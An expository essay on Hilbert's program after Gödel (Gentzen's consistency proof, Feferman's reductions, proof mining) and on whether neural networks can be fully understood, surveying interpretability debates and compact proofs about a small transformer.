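Using these ordinals does not require infinite objects. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, writes every ordinal below ε₀ as a finite list whose members are themselves finite lists. If each pair of brackets stands for a list, some of the notations are:

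| Notation | Ordinal |
|---|---|
| `()` | 0 |
| `(())` | 1 |
| `(()())` | 2 |
| `((()))` | ω |
| `((())())` | ω + 1 |
| `((())(()))` | ω · 2 |
| `((()()))` | ω² |
| `(((())))` | ω^ω |

The members of a list cannot increase from left to right. If two lists differ at some place, the list with the larger member at the first such place is larger. If one list is the beginning of the other, the longer one is larger. A computer can compare any two notations this way.

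### Gentzen's consistency proof

Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in first-order arithmetic and defined a step that simplifies proofs, in some cases by removing an induction. Suppose a proof uses induction to show that 3 has some property, because 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. Gentzen's step replaces the induction with separate inferences from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The new proof may be longer, but its ordinal is smaller, because an induction adds more to the ordinal than any finite number of such inferences, much as ω is greater than every whole number.

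*Goodstein revisited* (2014) sets out how consistency follows:

1. Suppose that first-order arithmetic has a proof of a contradiction.
2. Gentzen's step turns it into another proof of a contradiction, with a smaller ordinal.
3. Repeating the step gives an endless falling sequence of ordinals below ε₀, and a computer could produce it.
4. No such sequence exists, so there is no proof of a contradiction.

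According to Chow, logicians have shown that everything in Gentzen's proof except line 4 can be formalized in PRA. So the proof's only assumption beyond finitism is that no computable sequence of ordinals below ε₀ decreases forever. First-order arithmetic cannot prove this, since it would then prove its own consistency. But Gentzen showed in 1943 that, for any particular ordinal below ε₀, first-order arithmetic can prove that no sequence starting from that ordinal decreases forever, so ε₀ is the exact limit of its methods. Ackermann used the same assumption in 1940 to give a correct consistency proof by Hilbert's method.

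Gentzen justified first-order arithmetic by using induction along a much longer ordering, but the logician Georg Kreisel pointed out that the two inductions apply to different properties. First-order arithmetic allows induction for properties with any number of "for all"s and "there is"s, while Gentzen needs his longer induction only for properties without any. A joke in *Five Conferences on Undecidability* (2007), that Gentzen proved induction up to ω consistent by using induction up to ε₀, leaves out this difference. As Chow puts it, PRA with Gentzen's assumption is neither weaker nor stronger than first-order arithmetic. Each proves things that the other does not.

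Whether the assumption is finitistic depends on how far one can extend the argument about pairs and triples. Zach explains that the argument works for sequences of any fixed length but does not extend to ω^ω in the same way. Tait placed the limit of finitistic reasoning at ω^ω, while Gaisi Takeuti tried to justify induction up to ε₀ finitistically. Bourbaki, the group of French mathematicians, considered the certainty of such reasoning "essentially a matter of personal psychology for each mathematician", as quoted in *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021).

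Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, went further in a 2010 lecture. He did not find Gentzen's proof convincing and seriously suspected that first-order arithmetic was inconsistent. Chow replies that Gentzen argued for his assumption by an induction that is unremarkable by the normal standards of mathematics, rather than simply declaring it self-evident. If Voevodsky would accept only a proof in a system strictly weaker than arithmetic, then by Gödel's theorem no consistency proof could have satisfied him. Chow grants that someone might reject the assumption because no program can always find where a sequence of ordinals stops decreasing. But anyone who rejects all uncomputable mathematics for this reason must also reject the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem.

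Gentzen's proof will not persuade someone who doubts line 4, but it replaces a general doubt about arithmetic with a doubt about one statement about finite lists.

### Attempts to avoid the extra assumption

Gentzen's assumption would be unnecessary if Gödel's theorem allowed a finitistic consistency proof. Michael Detlefsen questioned how logicians express consistency, and he also appealed to a version of the ω-rule. This rule lets one conclude that every number has a property after showing that 0 has it, 1 has it, and so on. If a finitist may use such a rule, then some finitistic reasoning cannot be formalized, and Gödel's argument no longer applies. But Zach reports that Aleksandar Ignjatović raised serious doubts about whether Detlefsen's version is acceptable.

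Detlefsen also argued that Hilbert needed to justify only the useful part of infinite mathematics. This part excludes proofs too long for people to understand and proofs more complex than a finitist proof of the same theorem. It might be too weak for Gödel's theorems to apply. But selecting proofs by their usefulness does not give a list of axioms, so it is hard to say exactly what a consistency proof would have to cover.

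More recently, the logician Sergei Artemov argued that Con(T) is the wrong sentence to try to prove. In his view, consistency is a series of claims, one for each derivation, that the derivation does not end in a contradiction. He gave a uniform way to prove all these claims in first-order arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem does not rule out.

The usual answer is that a proof of each claim is not enough. A finitist can easily show that first-order arithmetic proves every one of them. If a derivation does not end in 0 = 1, a calculation in arithmetic confirms this. If it does, arithmetic is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. To conclude that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, one must also trust that whatever arithmetic proves is true, and the consistency proof was supposed to justify that trust. Artemov's construction is much less trivial,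 but critics hold that it needs the same final step from provability to truth.

### Feferman's reductions

After Gentzen, logicians worked out ordinals for stronger and stronger systems. Solomon Feferman complained that as the ordinals grew more complicated, the results meant less and less to outsiders. Someone who has no opinion about an enormous ordering doesn't learn much from a proof that a system is consistent if that ordering has no endless descent.

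Feferman preferred to compare systems that people already had reasons to accept or reject. His 1988 survey of such comparisons, *Hilbert's program relativized*, connects each result to a philosophical aim, sometimes one that went beyond Hilbert's. In a relativized program, the trusted base may be stronger than finitistic reasoning, and the system to be justified may be only part of mathematics.

Suppose T₁ is the system to be justified, T₂ is the trusted base, and we care about some class of sentences. As Zach gives Feferman's definition, a proof-theoretic reduction of T₁ to T₂ is a computable function f that meets two conditions:

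- whenever x is a proof in T₁ of a sentence in the class, f(x) is a proof of the same sentence in T₂;
- T₂ proves that f always does this.

The first condition makes T₁ conservative over T₂ for that class and provides a method for finding the new proof. The second lets someone who trusts only T₂ check that the method works. Sieg's procedure for turning WKL₀ proofs into PRA proofs is a reduction in this sense. If the class includes 0 = 1, T₂ also proves that if T₂ is consistent, so is T₁.

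Rathjen and Toppel (2019), in *On Relating Theories*, also require that f be primitive recursive and that PRA prove that f works. Feferman's examples meet this stricter standard in practice. A finitist can therefore agree that a reduction is correct while rejecting its trusted base.

Rathjen and Toppel prefer reductions to the more familiar method of translating the objects and axioms of one system into those of another. WKL₀ has a reduction to PRA but no such translation into it. A translation would need something in PRA to stand for each infinite set, whereas a reduction only has to carry over the theorems in the chosen class. Translation can also be too permissive. For example, first-order arithmetic plus the false axiom that first-order arithmetic is inconsistent can be translated into ordinary first-order arithmetic, yet it proves a false sentence about whole numbers.

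The table shows four reductions and what each requires a person to accept.

| System to be justified | Trusted base | What one has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| WKL₀ | PRA | Finitistic reasoning |
| First-order arithmetic | The same axioms with constructive logic | Constructive reasoning about whole numbers |
| Feferman's system W | First-order arithmetic | The whole numbers as a finished collection |
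| A very strong part of Z₂ (Σ¹₂ choice with bar induction) | Martin-Löf's type theory | A constructive theory of types |

W is named after Hermann Weyl, who showed that large parts of analysis need only sets defined by conditions on whole numbers. Feferman designed an earlier system of this kind in the late 1970s, also conservative over first-order arithmetic. Kohlenbach (1999), in *Foundational and Mathematical Uses of Higher Types*, explains that these systems treat functions directly instead of coding them as sets of numbers. Feferman proposed that all or almost all of the mathematics scientists use can be developed in W.

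The last row of the table covers far more than W. According to Rathjen and Toppel, most theorems classified by reverse mathematics need much weaker axioms than the system in that row. They conclude that almost all Π⁰₂ theorems of ordinary mathematics are true by constructive standards.

Feferman used the reduction of W to argue against the philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, who held that we should believe in the objects of set theory because science cannot do without them. He answered that if W is enough for science, then science depends on nothing beyond first-order arithmetic. In his view, this "completely vitiated" arguments from indispensability.

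### What the reductions are worth

Simpson and Feferman spoke at a symposium on Hilbert's program in Washington, D.C., on December 29, 1985. Simpson praised the work of Gentzen, Gödel and Feferman as ingenious and scientifically valuable, but he wrote that their results "are not contributions to Hilbert's Program" because none of them rests on a finitistic base. In his view, Hilbert chose finitism because it has a clear physical meaning and all scientific thought depends on it. He therefore thought that a reduction to something else does not give mathematics the same support.

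Simpson is right that Hilbert set a finitistic standard and that these results do not meet it. But Hilbert also wanted to answer Brouwer, who accepted constructive methods that go beyond finitism. The reduction of first-order arithmetic to its constructive version answers Brouwer's doubts about whether classical arithmetic is consistent, although it is not a finitistic justification. As Zach reads him, Hilbert's fundamental aim was to study mathematical reasoning mathematically, and later proof theory continued that work.

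Feferman wanted to know which parts of mathematics the followers of each philosophy can keep and which they must give up. His case did not depend on fidelity to Hilbert. The reductions show that someone who refuses to believe in infinite sets need not abandon most of mathematics, contrary to what many people supposed. They are useful even to someone who has not decided which trusted base to accept.

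The philosopher Thomas Hofweber agreed that such results show which axioms suffice for which theorems. In *Proof-Theoretic Reduction as a Philosopher's Tool*, Hofweber (2000) asks whether they also help with larger questions, such as whether mathematical objects exist. Feferman's reductions don't show that one theory is a special case of another, as reductions in science do, or that one kind of thing is really another, as a reduction of mental events to physical events would. These other uses of the word "reduction" suggest that Feferman's results help with the larger questions. But a proof that infinite sets add no new theorems about finite objects doesn't show that infinite sets are finite objects.

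Even a full translation between two theories would not show that they are about the same thing. A formal theory of physics can be translated into a suitable theory of numbers, but physics is still not about numbers.

Hofweber also considers whether a reduction shows that infinite mathematics is merely a tool for proving finite results. The reduction shows that people can use it that way, but whether it is merely a tool depends on what mathematicians use it for, and they did not develop the theory of real numbers to prove more facts about whole numbers.

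These objections block the inference from "W reduces to arithmetic" to "only numbers exist". But Feferman's reply to Quine and Putnam does not depend on that inference, because he denies only that the success of science gives us a reason to believe in large infinite sets. Hofweber allows that reductions can help to limit or refute a philosophical view. He also argues that, given certain views he is sympathetic to, they have a limited positive role in philosophy.

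### Kreisel's question about proofs

Kreisel suggested a use for proof theory that does not depend on doubts about consistency. According to Kohlenbach, he asked what we learn from a proof by restricted means beyond the fact that the theorem is true. We may learn a method of computation or an explicit bound that the original author never stated. Kreisel called the search for such information "unwinding" a proof.

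Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes contains a bound of this kind. For any prime p, p! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. Dividing p! + 1 by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1, so every prime factor of p! + 1 is larger than p. So the next prime after p is at most p! + 1. The proof thus limits how far we have to search for a larger prime, which we couldn't learn from the theorem's statement that one exists. For p = 7, the bound is 5,041 (71 × 71, so not itself prime), while the next prime is 11.

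The bound improves if we multiply only the primes up to p instead of all the whole numbers. Applying this repeatedly, starting from 2, shows that the nth prime is at most 2^(2^(n−1)). For the tenth prime, which is 29, this bound has 155 digits.

Leonhard Euler proved the same theorem differently, and his proof contains a much better bound. He showed that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, could not do so if there were only finitely many primes. To extract a bound, we can take N to be the number just before the nth prime, so that the numbers from 1 to N have no prime factors except the first n − 1 primes.

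1. Every term of the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N appears when we multiply out (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)(1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) and so on, with one bracket for each of those primes.
2. The bracket for a prime q equals q/(q − 1), so the product is 2/1 × 3/2 × 5/4 × 7/6 and so on.
3. This is at most 2/1 × 3/2 × 4/3 × … × n/(n − 1), which equals n.
4. The sum is larger than the natural logarithm of N + 1. So the logarithm of the nth prime is less than n, and the nth prime is less than eⁿ.

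Euler's proof that there are infinitely many primes gives an upper bound of 22,026 on the tenth prime. Euclid's proof gives a far larger one, and knowing only that the theorem is true gives neither bound.

### The dispute over Littlewood's theorem

In the 1950s Kreisel claimed a much more impressive result of this sort. Wherever anyone had checked, the number of primes up to x was smaller than a standard estimate, li(x). J. E. Littlewood proved that the count must eventually exceed the estimate, but gave no bound on where this first happens. His proof proceeds one way if the Riemann hypothesis is true and another if it is false, and nobody knew which was the case. Kreisel claimed that unwinding the proof gave an explicit bound, a stack of three or four exponentials.

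In a mailing-list message titled *Kreisel's "unwinding" program*, Feferman (1998) summarized his detailed study of the argument. He had found the expected details "either problematic or simply missing" and called for a new examination of the case. He also blamed Kreisel for persuading some outsiders that logic is worthwhile only when it helps with hard problems in other fields. Yet Feferman, who had been a close colleague of Kreisel's for almost twenty years, credited him with doing perhaps more than anyone else to promote proof theory over some forty years.

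The example of Euclid shows that unwinding can work, and the missing details do not count against it in general. They do show that knowing a bound can be extracted in principle is not enough, and that someone has to extract it.

### Proof mining in analysis

Ulrich Kohlenbach and others later did this for many proofs in analysis, in research now called proof mining. They needed better tools than a general reduction to PRA. Such a reduction would satisfy a finitist, but Kohlenbach points out that most of the primitive recursive algorithms it yields, and the bounds they give, are far too complex to be of any use to mathematicians.

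Kohlenbach gets smaller bounds by looking at the form of the lemmas in a proof. A lemma of the form "every number has some checkable property" contains no existence claim, so it adds nothing to the bound. One can treat it as an axiom, even if its proof is highly non-constructive, and unwind only the rest of the main proof, which saves a great deal of work.

The techniques usually don't come from Gentzen's proof. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) mentions, among others, methods based on an interpretation of arithmetic that Gödel published in 1958. Roughly, the interpretation replaces "for every x there is a y" with a function that computes y from x, and "if A, then B" with functions that turn the information in a proof of A into the information needed for B. One can then build the function for a proof's conclusion by working through the proof line by line.

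Some of Kohlenbach's early results concern approximation by polynomials. For a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, exactly one polynomial of a given degree or less has the smallest possible maximum error. This uniqueness raises a numerical question about how close two such polynomials must be to each other if their maximum errors are both close to the smallest possible.

The question is easier if we measure error by least squares. Suppose the smallest possible error is E, and two polynomials both have errors of at most E + η. The polynomial halfway between them has an error of at least E, so the square of the distance between the two is at most 8Eη + 4η². This distance shrinks to 0 as η does, which proves uniqueness and gives a rate.

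For the maximum error, the standard uniqueness proofs use the fact that a continuous function attains its maximum. That is one of the theorems for which Simpson needed weak König's lemma, the principle about infinite trees. Kohlenbach still extracted explicit rates from these proofs. He recalls that this work led to a general procedure for eliminating the lemma from proofs, which gave new results of the kind Simpson wanted.

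Sometimes there is no computable rate to extract. A sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that never rises must approach a limit, but for some computable sequences of this kind, no program can compute how far to go before the sequence is within a given distance of its limit. Kreisel's approach was to ask for less. Given any computable rule g that assigns a later position g(n) to each position n, we can look for an n such that the sequence falls by less than 0.01 between n and g(n), instead of a position after which it stays almost constant forever.

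That question has an explicit answer. One of the first 101 positions in the list 0, g(0), g(g(0)), … must work. Otherwise the sequence would fall by at least 0.01 on each of 101 successive stretches, or more than 1 in total. In 2009 Kohlenbach and Laurențiu Leuștean found an explicit bound of this weaker kind for a version of the mean ergodic theorem, which concerns the long-run averages of a repeated process.

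## Is complete understanding of a neural network impossible?

Gödel proved that the full aim of Hilbert's program was out of reach. Interpretability researchers have no such proof about understanding neural networks completely, but they are reducing their aims. The main long-term aim of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic was to understand networks fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety within about 18 months. This may be sensible even if complete understanding is possible. Whether it is possible depends partly on what "complete" means.

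### What "complete" could mean

In December 2025 a researcher published a defence of ambitious interpretability, the aim of understanding completely how a network works. A commenter asked what complete understanding would mean and considered three answers.

In the most demanding sense, complete understanding means that one person understands the whole network and can answer any question about it without handing the work to another system. The commenter thought this unattainable because networks absorb much of the world's detail and nobody can remember all of it. Suppose a network has memorized a million unrelated eight-digit telephone numbers. No description that reproduces its answers can be much shorter than the list, which would fill about 2,700 pages at 3,000 digits a page. A person can still understand that the network looks numbers up in a table, and how it does so, without memorizing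 the table.

Perhaps a person who understands a network only has to be able to answer any particular question about it, given enough time, by studying just the relevant details. The commenter replied that we can't know which details are relevant without ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Suppose someone asks whether a network always adds two numbers correctly, and we have found a circuit that adds. A few other neurons may respond to one rare phrase and change the answer. To be certain that the network always adds correctly, we have to show that it contains no such neurons.

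This seems right for questions about what a network always or never does, but it is less convincing as an argument that someone must hold all the detail in mind. One could go through the parts one at a time and record what each cannot do, much as mathematicians check a long proof line by line. The work would still grow with the size of the network, and for a large one people would probably have to leave most of it to a computer.

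The least demanding answer is that a person's conclusions rest on good heuristic arguments, which are not proofs but are much more reliable than the results of less ambitious methods. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this but had come to think networks compensate for damage in ways that make it hard in practice. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call such a modest aim "ambitious". The defender admitted that the field had no precise definition of full understanding and that full understanding might not be achievable.

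### Rice's theorem and the number of possible inputs

Some critics think Rice's theorem, from 1953, already proves that complete understanding is impossible. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can examine every program and correctly decide whether it has such a property.

Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. Suppose, for example, that a procedure could decide whether any given program eventually prints "yes". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P without printing anything and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when P stops, so we could apply the procedure to it to find out whether P stops.

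Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove something about a particular program. The theorem also depends on programs that may run forever, which a neural network by itself does not do. A language model's network takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If the input has a maximum length, there are only finitely many inputs, so in principle one could settle any question about the network's outputs by running it on all of them.

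In practice, there are far too many inputs to check. With 50,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions, there are 50,000 to the power 1,000, or about 10^4699. A computer checking a billion billion inputs every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10^36 by now. Even a complete list of outputs would not explain how the network produced any of them.

Rice's theorem does apply to some larger systems. A suitable language model combined with an unlimited memory that it can read and write can imitate any computer, and no single procedure can predict what every such system will do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that mechanistic interpretability explains models, but it is systems built around models that act in the world. Explaining the model may therefore not be enough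 if the surrounding software is complicated or many models interact.

Still, a person can understand how a system works without being able to predict everything it will do. For example, a system could run a short program that searches for a contradiction in Z₂. We would know exactly how the program works, but if Z₂ is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem we can't prove in Z₂ that the program will never find one.

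### How hard it is to find a circuit

Other formal results are closer to what interpretability researchers do. Suppose a small network has three detectors, A, B and C, and three checks. Each check passes if at least one of its two detectors is on, and the network outputs 1 only if all three checks pass. On one input, all three detectors are on. We want the smallest circuit that still outputs 1 when we ablate the detectors outside it by switching them off.

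| Detectors left on | Check 1 (A or B) | Check 2 (B or C) | Check 3 (A or C) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | passes | passes | passes | 1 |
| A and B | passes | passes | passes | 1 |
| A and C | passes | passes | passes | 1 |
| B and C | passes | passes | passes | 1 |
| A only | passes | fails | passes | 0 |

By symmetry, B or C alone also fails, so the smallest circuit needs two detectors. Here we can try every combination, but 100 detectors have about 10^30 combinations. With many detectors and checks, the task becomes the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can find the smallest circuit in every network in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

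In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied many versions of this task for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of neurons arranged in successive layers. They proved that many of the searches are intractable, often even when an approximate answer is acceptable. They also found more modest searches that fast algorithms can carry out.

These worst-case theorems imply that every fast method fails on some networks, but a trained network need not be one of them. People solve many large set cover problems in practice because real cases often have structure that the hardest ones lack. Nobody has shown whether training gives networks similar structure that makes their circuits easy to find.

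The table also shows that three circuits of the same size work equally well, so one researcher might report that A and B produce the behaviour, and another that B and C do. Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 using simple logical functions and networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that in some cases several algorithms fitted the same network. The study shows that the usual tests can fail to single out one explanation, though it does not prove that explanations of large networks are ambiguous.

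A stricter test removes some of the ambiguity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful if it matches the network's activations at every layer as well as its outputs. In the example, the circuit of A and B fails this test because it leaves C off, but C is on in the real network. To pass, an explanation has to include all three detectors, which is more than it needs to predict the output. A researcher may therefore have to choose between the shortest explanation and the most accurate one.

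### How precise an explanation has to be

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", a phrase they take from Dmitry Vaintrob, and that one must choose how to measure precision. Steering a model roughly requires less precision than guaranteeing that it is safe. The most precise possible explanation would include a lot of noise that nobody wants explained.

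The best explanation also depends on the concepts that people bring to it. Even a sparse autoencoder, which may seem to discover a network's features without any human theory, relies on the assumptions that each feature is rarely active and that features combine by addition. If either assumption is wrong, the autoencoder will still produce components, but they may not be the ones the network uses.

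Another difficulty is that a correct low-level explanation may not lead to a higher-level one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to physics, where it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. They think this obstacle can be overcome.

Neither these limits nor the optimistic view has been proved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks use to generalize to new data. They conjecture that people can, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The principle does not cover memorized facts such as the telephone numbers, so even if it is true, a person might understand all of a network's general methods and still not know everything in it.

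### What autoencoders and ablation miss

Sparse autoencoders, one of researchers' main tools, never reconstruct a network's activations perfectly. The difference, called the reconstruction error, is part of what remains unexplained.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million components to reconstruct GPT-4's internal activity. When they replaced the original activity with the reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder may have missed only a small fraction of the activity, but losing that fraction undid the improvement from most of GPT-4's training.

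Even if autoencoders improve, a low error would not show that they had found anything the network learned. Researchers have trained them on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the common summary scores are often a poor way to tell. This may be because the text itself has structure that even a random network preserves.

Self-repair complicates ablation because other parts of a network make up for the part a researcher has removed. Language models contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Some of them, called negative heads, lower the score of an answer that other heads raise. Suppose one head adds 6 points to the score of the right word, another adds 2, and a later negative head takes away half of the total, leaving 4. If we ablate the first head, the second still adds 2 and the negative head takes away 1,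 leaving 1. The score falls by only 3, although the ablated head was adding 6.

In the network with three detectors, ablating any one changes nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that none matters. Testing them in pairs would correct the mistake. But a network with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs, and sometimes three or more parts back each other up.

Self-repair and reconstruction error make explanations hard to check, but they don't prove there is nothing to find. They may also show that researchers have been using the wrong tools. The defender of ambitious interpretability wrote in December 2025 that every existing method still scored exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone had devised. He took this to mean that the field had plenty of room to measure progress.

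### The case that most neurons are readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence and was wrong about the main obstacle. Researchers had turned to autoencoders because they believed that superposition made single neurons unreadable, a view Cammarata had helped establish while working with Olah on early circuits research.

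Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Its most famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another well-known example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there to recover later. Cammarata reexamined the circuit and found that no later neuron uses that combination.

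Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and network size. Cammarata then varied the size over a 300-fold range. The neurons in a smaller network covered broader categories, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars. Superposition would instead lead one to expect a smaller network to pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

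Estimates of how much of a language model is interpretable have risen greatly. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. It found that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

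The figures depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might call this two unrelated jobs, while Cammarata sees one job that has grown. The percentages also change with how many of a neuron's weak activations one includes. Cammarata warns against relying on a single score and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

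In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported more detailed measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the neurons in such a model belong to groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. When the Goodfire team ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

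The team then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second AI model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron had caused, as a share of the most that this method could repair.
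- The descriptions let a model write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The last two results are more impressive, because distinguishing a neuron's preferred passages from random ones is fairly easy. The repair test shows that the descriptions capture some, but not all, of what the model uses. The descriptions are least accurate for weak activations. The Goodfire team adds that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

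Shone and Dunlap's research for Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), looks at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two questions that seem unrelated, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John".

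In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact may be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested readable neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

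### From readable neurons to a readable network

Several researchers criticized Cammarata's essay. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Nanda also thought Cammarata was using the word "readable" too loosely.

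Goodfire's measurements, which appeared three weeks later, partly address the complaint that the essay was a hunch, but they don't address Hilton's objection. Still, Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% conflict less than they seem to, because Cammarata was counting neurons whose job one can name, while Hilton was describing a model's workings as a whole. One can know what every neuron responds to and still not know how thousands of them together produce a lie or a correct proof. Cammarata accepts that the findings are not a full solution and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

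The number of neurons a model needs on each token is large and grows with the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token for its loss to rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's experiment. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed still rose, because the larger models have so many more neurons.

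| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If 3% of the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model resisted explanation, about the share Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, more than 8,000 of the neurons needed for each token would be unexplained. The neurons also form about 41 billion pairs, and although most pairs probably don't matter, researchers still have to find the ones that do.

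Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is always active, whichever other experts the router chooses. Goodfire's experiment left this expert intact. inneratom-ai calculated that, with the shared expert counted, the experiment had kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share that the model needs to 12%.

A model can also fail completely on rare inputs with only a small rise in average loss. Suppose a model's average loss is 2 and ablation raises the loss by 20 on one token in a million. The average then rises by 0.00002, or 0.001%. An average therefore cannot support a claim as strong as Olah's example, that a model will never lie.

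For the same reason, it matters which texts researchers use to test explanations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so explaining its behaviour well on ordinary text may not be enough. The post proposes tests on nonsense, on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests that an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does.

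The connections between neurons are a separate problem. The parts of a language model communicate through the residual stream, a long list of numbers that each part reads from and adds to. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in this stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but the connections between them would still be hard to read.

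A stream of only two numbers shows how this happens. We can draw its contents as an arrow on a flat page and store three features as directions 120 degrees apart. A neuron that detects the first feature measures how far the arrow points in that feature's direction. When only the second feature is present, with strength 1, the neuron measures −1/2 instead of 0. The weights therefore appear to connect the second feature to the neuron, even if that connection does nothing useful.

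In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku had earlier found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens, and suspected that these were interference. If researchers could identify interference weights accurately, they might be able to remove them and recover the smaller set of connections that the model was really learning. Turner and colleagues are studying how to do this in a language model with a single layer.

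## Short proofs about a small transformer

Researchers usually test an explanation of a network by experiment, which covers only the inputs they try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (June 2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed the stricter test of using the explanation to prove a bound on the network's performance. Running a network on every possible input already proves how accurate it is, so they looked for a compact proof, one much shorter than checking every input. If an explanation is right, it should let us skip most of the checking. The paper began a small line of research whose results come closer to the logicians' theorems than anything else in interpretability.

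### Finding the largest of four numbers

The network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, few enough to check them all, so one can compare any proved bound on the network's accuracy with its true accuracy.

The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only one layer, a single attention head and no neurons. The head gives each of the four numbers a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of the information from the four positions. The model has about 8,300 trained parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the copies answer correctly 99.92% of the time.

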